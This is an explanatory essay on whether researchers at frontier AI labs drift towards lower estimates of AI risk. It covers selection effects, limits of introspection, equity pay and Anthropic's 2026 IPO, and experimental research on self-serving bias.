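# Belief drift about AI risk among researchers who join frontier labs

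## What belief drift is and what can be mistaken for it

Belief drift is a change in a person's private estimate of AI risk, after joining a lab, that comes from the position rather than from better evidence. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or do comparable damage, and a number of them work for the companies building it. Many took the job because of the danger, hoping to make the systems safer from the inside. Two years later, such a researcher may be less worried, or may say less about the risk. She may have learned something reassuring, or the pay, shares, colleagues and routine may have made her calmer whatever the evidence.

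Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their research falls roughly into safety work, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous, and capabilities work, which aims to make them more capable. The line between the two is blurred. One example, from the 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. It is widely regarded as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people who want their work to do good.) The blurred line matters here because a person can move gradually from one kind of work to the other without having to decide to.

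A risk estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The same number can mean different things. One person's 10% may cover extinction this century, another's may cover any permanent loss of human control by 2040, and a third person's may assume that governments step in. A person's estimate can therefore fall because they have changed the outcome, time frame or assumptions behind it without saying so.

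### The advisers' warning

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied. One told readers to "always assume that you are psychologically affected by the environment you work in". In this adviser's experience, people at capabilities labs tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, will be fairly easy. The adviser attributed much of this to social conformity and motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to be true.

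Another adviser imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing with some reason to think the risk is overblown. This person never hears an argument for that conclusion that they would have accepted at the start.

80,000 Hours passed on the warning in the first version of its career review, in June 2023, and kept it in the substantially updated version of August 2024. It has always added that a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely, because the leading labs themselves show some concern about the risks.

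This is thin evidence. Two of the eleven replies directly raise the danger of changed views, and the story of the new recruit is one its author "would not be surprised to hear", not one the author reports having heard. The phrase "have or develop" also covers both people who arrived with a calm view and people who acquired one. The advisers do provide a rough test for drift, which is whether the person would have accepted the argument before taking the job. The test is a little too strict, since people who learn a subject properly come to accept arguments they once had no means of judging. A fairer test would be whether someone equally expert, with no stake in the answer, would find the same evidence persuasive.

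### Three things that can change

The description "less worried, or says less" covers more than one kind of change. A researcher has a private estimate of AI risk, a public stance (what she says openly about that risk), and a belief about whether working at the lab is justified. Any of these can change without the others.

A researcher's estimate of AI risk is easily confused with her case for taking a lab job. Her estimate is roughly the chance of catastrophe if she takes the job. Whether the job is justified, as far as risk goes, depends on how much her taking it changes that chance. For a single employee, the change is tiny and could go in either direction. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% has a reason to stay if she thinks her work lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point, while a colleague who puts it at 2% has a reason to leave if he thinks his work raises it by the same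 amount. 80,000 Hours relies on this distinction when it argues that some roles reduce risk even at a company that is making matters worse overall.

According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Richard Ngo, who had worked at the company since 2021, told colleagues when he resigned that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. He could have come to doubt the value of his job without changing the estimate of AI risk he held when he joined.

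Researchers' public stance can also differ from their private beliefs. The journalist Jasmine Sun has been interviewing frontier-lab researchers off the record, and she described what she heard to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea, and many called it a scary time. She found a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses were coming within a few years, among people who were continuing the work regardless. She also said that "doomer" had become an insult in Silicon Valley, which gives people a reason to keep such thoughts to themselves. Most of this concerns jobs, so it doesn't measure anyone's p(doom), but it illustrates how people can be seriously worried and still be set on building AI.

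The private estimate can also change alone, and this is the hardest case to spot. A safety researcher's estimate might fall from 20% to 10% while she keeps giving the same talks and doing the same job for the same stated reasons, so nobody else would know. Of the three possible changes, only this one could count as belief drift, and only if better evidence did not cause it.

### Five explanations for a calmer lab

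If a survey finds that lab staff give lower risk estimates than comparable researchers elsewhere, there are at least five possible explanations.

- Calmer people join. Some of the gloomiest replies in 80,000 Hours' collection tell readers not to advance the frontier at all, and a worried researcher who takes that advice never enters a lab's average. Companies also prefer recruits who believe in what they are doing. 80,000 Hours cautions applicants that the staff they meet "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions".
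- Worried people leave. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned complaining that safety had taken second place to products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported. Fortune (2025) covered the departure of Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, who called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble".
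- Insiders learn something true. They have stronger models to study, more computing power and results that nobody has published. A safety method may work better than the public literature suggests. Colleagues may also simply have good arguments, a possibility that 80,000 Hours grants alongside its warning.
- Insiders say less than they believe. Caution about one's career would be enough to produce this, and contracts can add to it. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a current or former employee to criticise the company.
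- Beliefs drift. The same people, asked in private, give lower numbers than they used to, and the evidence they have seen does not account for the fall.

Only the last of these is belief drift. All five could easily occur at the same lab, and the survey would combine their effects into a single number.

### What selection does to an average

When worried staff leave a lab, the average estimate of risk among its researchers can fall without anyone changing their mind. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who enters or leaves them. In an invented example, a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 50 put the risk at 20% and 50 put it at 5%, so the mean is 12.5%. If 20 of the worried researchers resign, the mean among the remaining 80 falls to (30 × 20 + 50 × 5) ÷ 80, or about 10.6%. The table compares this case with two others that an outside observer might confuse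 with it.

| What happens | Who is in the lab afterwards | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 at 20%, 50 at 5% | 12.5% |
| 20 worried researchers leave | 30 at 20%, 50 at 5% | 10.6% |
| 20 worried researchers leave and the lab hires 20 calm ones | 30 at 20%, 70 at 5% | 9.5% |
| Nobody leaves, and the worried half drifts down by 3.75 points | 50 at 16.25%, 50 at 5% | 10.6% |

The resignations and the drift produce the same yearly averages, so someone who saw only those averages couldn't tell which had occurred.

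Comparing the lab with outsiders makes the apparent drift look larger if the people who resign join the outside group. Suppose 100 researchers outside the lab have the same even split, and so the same mean of 12.5%. If the 20 leavers join them, the outside mean rises to 13.75%. The two groups started with the same mean and now differ by about three percentage points, although no one has changed their view.

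Selection can also hide drift. Some labs attract people because those people are worried about AI risk. If a safety team hires only researchers who put the risk at 20%, and all of them drift down to 15%, the team will still be more worried than an outside population averaging 12.5%. So evidence that lab staff worry more than other AI researchers would not show that their beliefs stayed the same after they joined.

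Better data would remove part of the difficulty. Recording researchers' estimates before they joined and asking the same people again later, including those who had left, would remove the effect of selection. Confidential answers would deal with much of the reticence. Learning and drift would still be hard to distinguish, because both involve a real fall in a person's private estimate. In principle, an independent expert could look at the same results and see whether her own estimate fell as far, but the most interesting results may be confidential. Learning and drift can also both contribute to a single change of mind. For example, six points of a ten-point fall might come from experiments and four from the influence of the people around the researcher.

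Outsiders are not a neutral baseline either, because someone who spends years among people who fear AI faces social pressure in the other direction. The adviser who imagined the drifting recruit recommended keeping "AI x-risk worriers" (people who worry about existential risk from AI) in one's social life. That might well preserve a recruit's original view, but this helps only if the view was about right.

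### Why asking people does not settle it

A researcher who is asked whether her beliefs have drifted may answer sincerely and still be wrong, because people are bad at detecting this sort of bias in themselves. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, a study of children, gives a standard explanation, called the introspection illusion. People assume that they can look inward and see how they formed a belief. Because bias mostly operates outside awareness, they find no trace of it and conclude that there was none. The children in the experiments, some as young as seven, rated other people as more likely than themselves to behave in biased ways.

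*Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) measured the same asymmetry in adults. Its 1,014 participants considered sixteen everyday situations in which an existing opinion might colour a judgement, such as a professor assessing a job candidate whom she personally likes. One group predicted their own reactions and the other predicted somebody else's, on a scale from −4 to +4 where a positive score meant that the judgement would follow the prior opinion. The average was 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for oneself, so participants saw themselves as almost unaffected. The difference is modest (0.43 standard deviations), and hypothetical cases about things like parties and football boots are far removed from a professional's view of extinction risk. The asymmetry was greater among people who believed more strongly that such bias is common, which is uncomfortable for a field whose members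 tend to know the literature on bias. It faded when participants judged themselves and others side by side.

Memory is a separate problem, because people who have changed their minds may not know it. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recorded students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In their first experiment, 128 of the students read a one-sided text 7 to 11 weeks later, then reported their current belief and tried to recall their original one. Students whose beliefs had shifted tended to remember their original belief as closer to their current one than it had been.

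Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that is closer to office life. High-school students discussed bussing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration, in small groups of like-minded people. In each group, a confederate of the experimenters argued hard for the opposite view. The students tended to move towards the confederate's position, and they later remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually been. A lab researcher who says "I never thought it was that likely" may be making the same mistake. Many AI researchers have published their earlier estimates, though, in blog posts for example, and these are more reliable than their memories.

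An outsider should learn very little from an insider's assurance that the job has not affected her. Suppose the outsider starts with a 40% suspicion that she is biased, and that 95% of biased people and 99% of unbiased people would say they are not. Hearing her say so reduces the suspicion from 40% to about 39%. These numbers are also invented, but any pair of rates that close together gives a similar result. Treating her denial as a sign of bias would be as much of a mistake as treating it as strong evidence that she is unbiased.

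None of this makes the calm view wrong, because a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. If critics treat every calm insider as compromised, no reassuring discovery made inside a lab could count as evidence, and the claim of belief drift would become unfalsifiable. Suspected bias is a reason to give less weight to a person's unsupported word. A researcher's shares in the company matter if all she can offer is that she has seen the models and is no longer worried, but not if she reports that a safety technique works and others can repeat the experiment.

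## How pay and equity at frontier labs could bias judgement of risk

Equity means shares, options or similar claims on a company's value that an employer gives as part of pay. At a frontier lab, its value depends heavily on the company continuing to build and sell better models. A researcher who holds equity therefore has a conflict of interest, because her duty to judge the danger well competes with her financial interest. That doesn't show that her judgement is bad. The pressure on her depends on how much equity she owns, when she can sell it and whether her opinion can affect its price.

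### How the labs pay people

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. The company also offers equity, and not only to engineers. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites a May 2024 advertisement for an administrative post that offered $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as a major part of total pay. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so recruits presumably cannot ask for cash instead of equity.

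Much of the equity is options. An option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price that the company sets when it grants the option, and the employee gains the difference if the share price rises above it. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The public offering in November 2026 priced the same shares at $83. Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares once they meet certain conditions.

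Vesting is the schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's own. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that a quarter of them vested after one year and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three. The grant is exceptionally large, but the four-year schedule is ordinary. Most of the company's restricted stock units also require four years of service. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, they carried a further condition linked to the company's registration for a public listing taking effect, so even employees who had completed their service had to wait for the listing to receive these shares.

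Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so the company may arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Selling early is one way to reduce a conflict of interest, but anyone who sold in this offer received less than a third of what the shares fetched seven months later.

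Anthropic also matches charitable gifts of shares. Staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company contributes three for every one they pledge. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

### What staff owned at the end of 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that price, staff equity was worth over $270 billion (Cameron, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, 2026). At the $83 offer price, it was worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for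 each of some 5,300 employees.

That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns, because most of the wealth is held by the people who were at Anthropic at the end of 2024, when it had only about 940 staff. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vested, according to Weinberg's New York Times analysis in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*.

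Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held more than $1 million in equity. Of those, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity. Both firms relied on models, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. Anthropic's filing does not disclose what individuals own.

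On 30 September staff options carried paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion would go only to people who kept working at the company. Staff also could not turn everything that had vested into cash. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's results for 2026, so a researcher assessing a new model in December 2026 probably still had most of her shares.

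OpenAI was still private at that point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company would not rush to list, as Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). By 1 December it had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors had shown less interest than it expected, so it was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion it had sought in September. A private company does not have to publish the detail in Anthropic's filing, so outsiders know far less about what OpenAI's staff own.

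### Knowing avoidance and wishful thinking

Suppose a researcher who owns shares in her lab suspects that a new model is unsafe. She might see that saying so would cost her money, and soften her report or decide not to run the next test, which is knowing avoidance. Or she might fall into wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning, in which she examines everything as honestly as she can but finds the reassuring arguments slightly more convincing than she would if she owned no shares.

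Strictly speaking, only wishful thinking produces belief drift. A researcher who knowingly avoids a conclusion still suspects that it is true, but avoiding it distorts her reports and public stance. The distinction is less clear if she keeps avoiding tests, since she may end up with a low risk estimate because she never collected the evidence that would have raised it.

Knowingly avoiding a conclusion about risk makes financial sense only for people whose conclusions can move the share price. Suppose a researcher has a $2 million stake, and a delay to the next model would reduce its value by 10%, or $200,000. If her report has a 1% chance of causing the delay, her expected loss from writing it is $2,000, which an engineer on $320,000 a year earns in under two working days. The table shows the same calculation for other people. The chances of causing a delay and the evaluator's stake are invented.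 The $44 million stake is the Anthropic average, and the $20 billion stake is a little less than each founder owns.

| Who reaches the worrying conclusion | Stake | Loss if the delay happens | Chance that her conclusion causes it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a modest stake | $2 million | $200,000 | 1% | $2,000 |
| Researcher with the average stake | $44 million | $4.4 million | 1% | $44,000 |
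| Risk evaluator | $10 million | $1 million | 30% | $300,000 |
| Founder who can order the delay | $20 billion | $2 billion | 100% | $2 billion |

Whatever the size of the stake, the expected loss is 0.1% of it for a researcher with a 1% chance of causing the delay, 3% for the evaluator and 10% for the founder. Most people would not falsify a safety report to avoid a 0.1% loss, especially when they also have professional pride and a reputation to consider. Knowing avoidance is therefore a weak explanation for calm among ordinary staff and a much stronger one among leaders and the people who assess new models. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The table gives some idea of how much money Anthropic's leaders and staff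 could lose by keeping that promise.

The 10% fall is an assumption too, and caution might not lower the share price at all. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its technology without restrictions. Axios noted that it was unclear whether these decisions had cost the company revenue overall, and its Claude app topped the US app charts after the dispute with the military. A disaster that a warning would have prevented could also cost shareholders far more than a delay. Staff who expected caution to raise the value of their shares would have no financial reason to suppress a warning, though they could still lose money if their lab stopped developing AI altogether.

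Wishful thinking doesn't depend on influence. The junior researcher is hoping for the whole $2 million, not the $2,000. If she concludes that the company ought to stop, she must accept either that the money may disappear or that it will come from something she thinks is wrong. If she concludes that the danger is manageable, she can look forward to the money with a clear conscience. Her opinion is very unlikely to change what the company does, so she loses almost nothing personally by being wrong. Her lack of influence therefore gives her little financial reason to get the answer right, just as it gives her little reason to suppress a report. Experiments are needed to test whether money shifts beliefs in this way.

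Selling some of their equity can also make employees more independent. An employee who sold 10% of a $44 million holding on the first day of trading would have had $4.4 million before tax, which is enough to let her resign. But unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for such shares, said that very few people had been leaving Anthropic and that staff understood what they could be giving up, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. He gave no figures, and some people do leave anyway. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and forfeited his equity. If Benson is right, unvested shares keep some worried people from resigning, and their presence would keep the lab's average risk estimate higher for as long as they stayed worried.

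### Scholl's argument about risk evaluators

Adam Scholl argued in 2024 that AI companies were making a very basic mistake by paying nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone inside the companies whose job was to warn of danger stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. He proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead.

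His argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. Evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, and an evaluator more often has to decide whether a strange test result deserves another week of work than whether to put her shares ahead of humanity's survival. Even an evaluator who would never hide a clear danger could resolve many such doubts in the company's favour.

Scholl's critics gave reasons for letting evaluators keep their shares. An evaluator who will lose a fortune by raising the alarm is more believable when she does, they said, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone who shares their losses. One participant in the discussion replied that a properly designed process would act on the estimate of risk itself, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seemed or what the warning had cost her. Even the person who made the case for equity thought that, on balance, labs should pay evaluators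 in cash.

Owning shares in her lab makes an evaluator's warnings more credible, but it makes her less credible when she says a model is safe, and a lab that regularly releases models depends on those all-clears. The added credibility also doesn't help if wishful thinking has stopped her from giving a warning.

Anthropic applies part of Scholl's reasoning to its board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect a majority of the directors, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". The company has not applied the same principle to everyone with influence over safety, as a prominent recruit showed when he discussed his own pay in public.

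### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

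Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was willing to take equity. Carlsmith agreed that it created a real conflict of interest. An employee with shares loses money when the company chooses safety over sales, and this could distort her beliefs or give her interests that differ from the world's. He thought refusing the shares would remove much of the problem, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

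He weighed this against the amount of money, which was too large for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of it. He also wanted security, freedom to change career or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family, and he acknowledged that these reasons were not all altruistic. He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their equity and they received nothing in exchange, safety work would pay much less than capabilities work, and some able researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

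Carlsmith's financial precautions are a reasonable defence against knowing avoidance, since someone who can afford to lose the money has less reason to fear losing it. They are a weaker defence against wishful thinking, because people can hope for money they don't need. Postponing the decision also means that by the time he considers whether the shares are distorting his judgement, they may already have influenced it.

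An Anthropic employee who held equity said in the discussion that it barely affected their decisions. They could hardly remember thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. They said that pledging half the shares to charity had been an easy choice, and that they would have tried harder to reduce their taxes if money strongly influenced them. The employee admitted to other biases, such as those from friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. In their view, whether a person lives in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how they see these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

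Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their choices, so never thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical but remained confident. The other participant is right about introspection, and any insider's denial of bias is weak evidence for the same reasons. But they did not answer the points about the pledge and the taxes, which are better evidence because they concern what the employee did. Even so, these are mainly evidence that the employee does not care much about getting rich. The employee could still have come to think too well of Anthropic's prospects for doing good.

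Friends and colleagues may well have a stronger effect than shares, though nobody in the exchange had measurements of either. But as someone in the same discussion pointed out, a second source of bias is no reason to leave the bias from shares in place. The two are also hard to separate at a company where almost everyone owns shares. An employee who gave up her shares would still spend her days with colleagues whose wealth depends on the company's success, and hear the arguments they found convincing.

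### Whether giving the shares away removes the bias

A pledge to charity reduces what an employee can gain for herself, but it does not stop her wanting the shares to rise. Suppose an early recruit has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half. Anthropic's match adds $15 million, so she keeps $5 million and the charities can expect $20 million. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost her $1 million before the pledge, but would now cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million.

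The pledge has halved her stake if she cares only about her own money, but if she cares equally about the charities' money, the amount she wants to protect has risen from $10 million to $25 million. For a later recruit who also cares equally about both, and who pledges a quarter of the same holding with a one-for-one match, it rises to $12.5 million. People who joined a lab to do good are likely to care a lot about the charities. They may also find this bias harder to notice than greed, because wanting more money for a good cause feels virtuous.

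The employee in the Carlsmith exchange conceded that pledged shares are a source of bias but thought a person's own pledge adds very little to it. The employee's reasoning was that colleagues with similar priorities have far more to give, so an altruist at Anthropic would want the company to prosper even if she owned nothing. This is a fair point about the matching calculation, since the extra $15 million may be small beside what everyone else plans to donate. It also means that an altruist cannot escape the conflict by giving up her own shares. Selling the donated shares promptly would at least lock in the value of her own gift, but until the company was listed, staff could sell only when it arranged a sale.

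Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the pledges are non-binding. A founder with $20 billion who kept the promise would still have $4 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $400 million and the causes she supports $1.6 billion. Even if they keep their pledges, the founders have very strong financial reasons to want the company to keep growing.

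### Anthropic's question about the stock going to zero

Anthropic's leaders appear to worry about how money affects its workforce. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios. All candidates go through a culture interview, and one applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI over safety concerns and its shares became worthless as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them. Two former employees said that this question was not originally part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, describe candidates being asked it in 2025.

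One person on Blind described answering honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The answer the company would prefer is easy to guess, and Fore reported that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for their interviews. The question may deter people who care only about money, but among other candidates it could favour those who are good at giving the expected answer over those who are candid about their incentives.

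Before she owns any shares, a candidate can sincerely say that she would accept losing a fortune for the sake of safety. Three years later, she may have $10 million in vested stock and a model to evaluate. She will face that choice between money and safety only if she first concludes that the model is dangerous.

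## What experiments and field studies show about money and belief

Comparing lab researchers with outsiders cannot show what money does to belief, because the researchers chose their employers. Surveys that compare toxicologists in industry with those in universities have the same problem. Experimenters avoid it by randomly choosing who gains from a particular answer. The two groups should then start with the same views on average, so any later difference must come from the incentive or from chance.

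Economists and psychologists have tested whether having a stake changes what people believe by assigning stakes at random in lawsuits, debates and shares. Where they could not do this, some have used records of what employees bet on or bought. These records are better evidence of belief than stated opinions because the employees stood to lose something if they were wrong.

### A lawsuit with one file and two sides

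In the best-known experiments, two players take opposite sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000, and the players have half an hour to agree on a payment. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has the same pages. A judge has also read them and decided that the driver owes $30,560. The players don't know this figure, but it becomes the payment if they can't agree. They also pay legal fees for every five minutes they go without a settlement.

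Before the bargaining, each player guesses the award and earns a small reward for getting close. A plaintiff gains nothing by fooling herself at this point, since a high guess cannot raise the award. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across a series of these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same three and the economist Colin Camerer varied when players learned which side they were on. Autor describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Some players learned their side before they read the file and made their guesses, while others learned it afterwards, just before bargaining. The stakes were tiny, since the defendant began with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. The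 researchers hypothesized that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to skew an unbiased estimate they have already made. As they predicted, pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle more often. The timing seemed to make no further difference once the analysis allowed for differences in how the players saw the case.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides before reading, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless judged the replication successful because the effect was in the same direction and players' tendency to weigh the legal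 arguments in their own favour statistically accounted for the whole fall in settlements.

That verdict is generous, because a small effect in the expected direction is weak support for a claim about timing if "no effect" explains the data better. The experimenters also randomized the timing but not how players weighed the arguments, so the finding about weighing is closer to a correlation than to an experimental result.

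If the timing effect is real, a researcher who studied AI risk for years before applying to a lab is like the player who made her guess before learning her side. Her first estimate is fairly safe, and any bias would affect how she reads later evidence. A graduate who first thinks hard about the subject after accepting an offer is like a player who knew her side before reading the case file, so bias could affect how the graduate reads all the evidence. However, the players who learned their side late began bargaining straight away and saw no new evidence, so the experiment can't be used to tell how long an estimate formed in advance lasts in a job.

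### What happened when players listed their own weaknesses

For *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues ran the same case with 98 MBA students at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All the students knew which side they were on before they read the case. About half of the pairs then received a short note explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each player in those pairs had to write down the weaknesses in theirs.

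| | Ordinary bargaining (26 pairs) | Players listed their weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of five-minute periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The gap of $21,783 between people who had read identical pages is more than a fifth of the entire claim. Wider gaps also made pairs less likely to settle. The guesses of pairs who settled differed by $6,562 on average, compared with $41,800 for the ten pairs who did not.

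Babcock and colleagues concluded that players who listed their weaknesses showed no self-serving bias, but their figures don't rule out quite a lot of it. The remaining gap of $4,676 has a standard error of $6,091, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to about $16,600. The exercise probably did reduce the gap, since a difference this large between the two groups would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. But plaintiffs also read in the note that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants read the reverse, so some players may have adjusted their guesses just because of that information.

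In earlier experiments with the same case, the team only told disputants about the bias, and this changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. These disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Knowing about motivated reasoning may therefore do little to protect lab researchers from it.

Business students bargaining for marks are in a very different position from a scientist judging whether a model is safe, but experience may not prevent self-serving judgements as much as one would hope. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students at twelve American law schools, describe earlier research as showing that lawyers are also prone to self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards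 that reached a similar conclusion about real negotiators. That study relied on a survey of which other school districts each side considered comparable, and Autor points out that the answers might have been strategic. A union negotiator might name well-paid districts because the comparison seems fair or because it helps in bargaining.

The lawsuit's case file is long and contains arguments for both sides, so a player, like a researcher at a lab, can reach a convenient conclusion without ignoring anything outright. But the lawsuit has a definite answer. A plaintiff who guessed $60,000 learns within the hour that the award was $30,560, while a researcher may never learn whether 5% or 20% was the better estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

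### Debaters who do not choose their side

A frontier lab needs people to explain its decisions to recruits, journalists and officials. Some of the people who give these explanations may come to believe them more firmly by repeating them.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debaters at international competitions, where they were randomly assigned to argue one side of a topical motion. The debaters were experienced and wanted to win. After learning their side, they shifted their beliefs about relevant facts towards it and became more confident that their position was right. Because the assignment was random, the shift can't be explained by debaters choosing the side they already agreed with.

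The shifts among debaters were smaller than those in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing and answering the opposing arguments. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which is hard to explain if the debaters were only being careless or showing loyalty to their team.

Nobody paid these debaters to hold a view, so equity can't be the only source of drift at a lab. A safety researcher paid only in cash could still talk herself into the company's position by writing its blog posts. Debaters also draw a new side for the next motion, which may undo some of the effect, while a company's employee argues for the same side for years. But a researcher who finds the company's case unconvincing can ask to work on something else. The experiment measured beliefs around a single debate, so it can't settle whether the shift grows over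 months of advocacy or levels off after the first week.

The direction of the shift would also depend on a researcher's role. Many safety researchers spend their working days trying to show that a model can deceive its users or help with an attack. That is more like being assigned to argue that the model is dangerous, and the same process could push their risk estimates up.

### Private judgements with a reward for accuracy

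*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compares how a conflict of interest affects people's public statements with how it affects their private judgements. It studies the conflict of an auditor who has to judge a company's accounts impartially while being close to people who want a particular answer.

Suppose an auditor thinks a business is worth $10 million but publicly says $12 million to please her client. If someone offers to pay her for an accurate private estimate, she should go back to $10 million. An auditor who has come to believe the higher figure will stay near $12 million and expect to be paid.

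Moore and colleagues found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Participants' private judgements were consistent with their public ones, and the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. This supports wishful thinking over knowing avoidance, but the evidence is indirect. A participant who thought the reward for objectivity was too small to bother about could also have repeated her public judgement in private.

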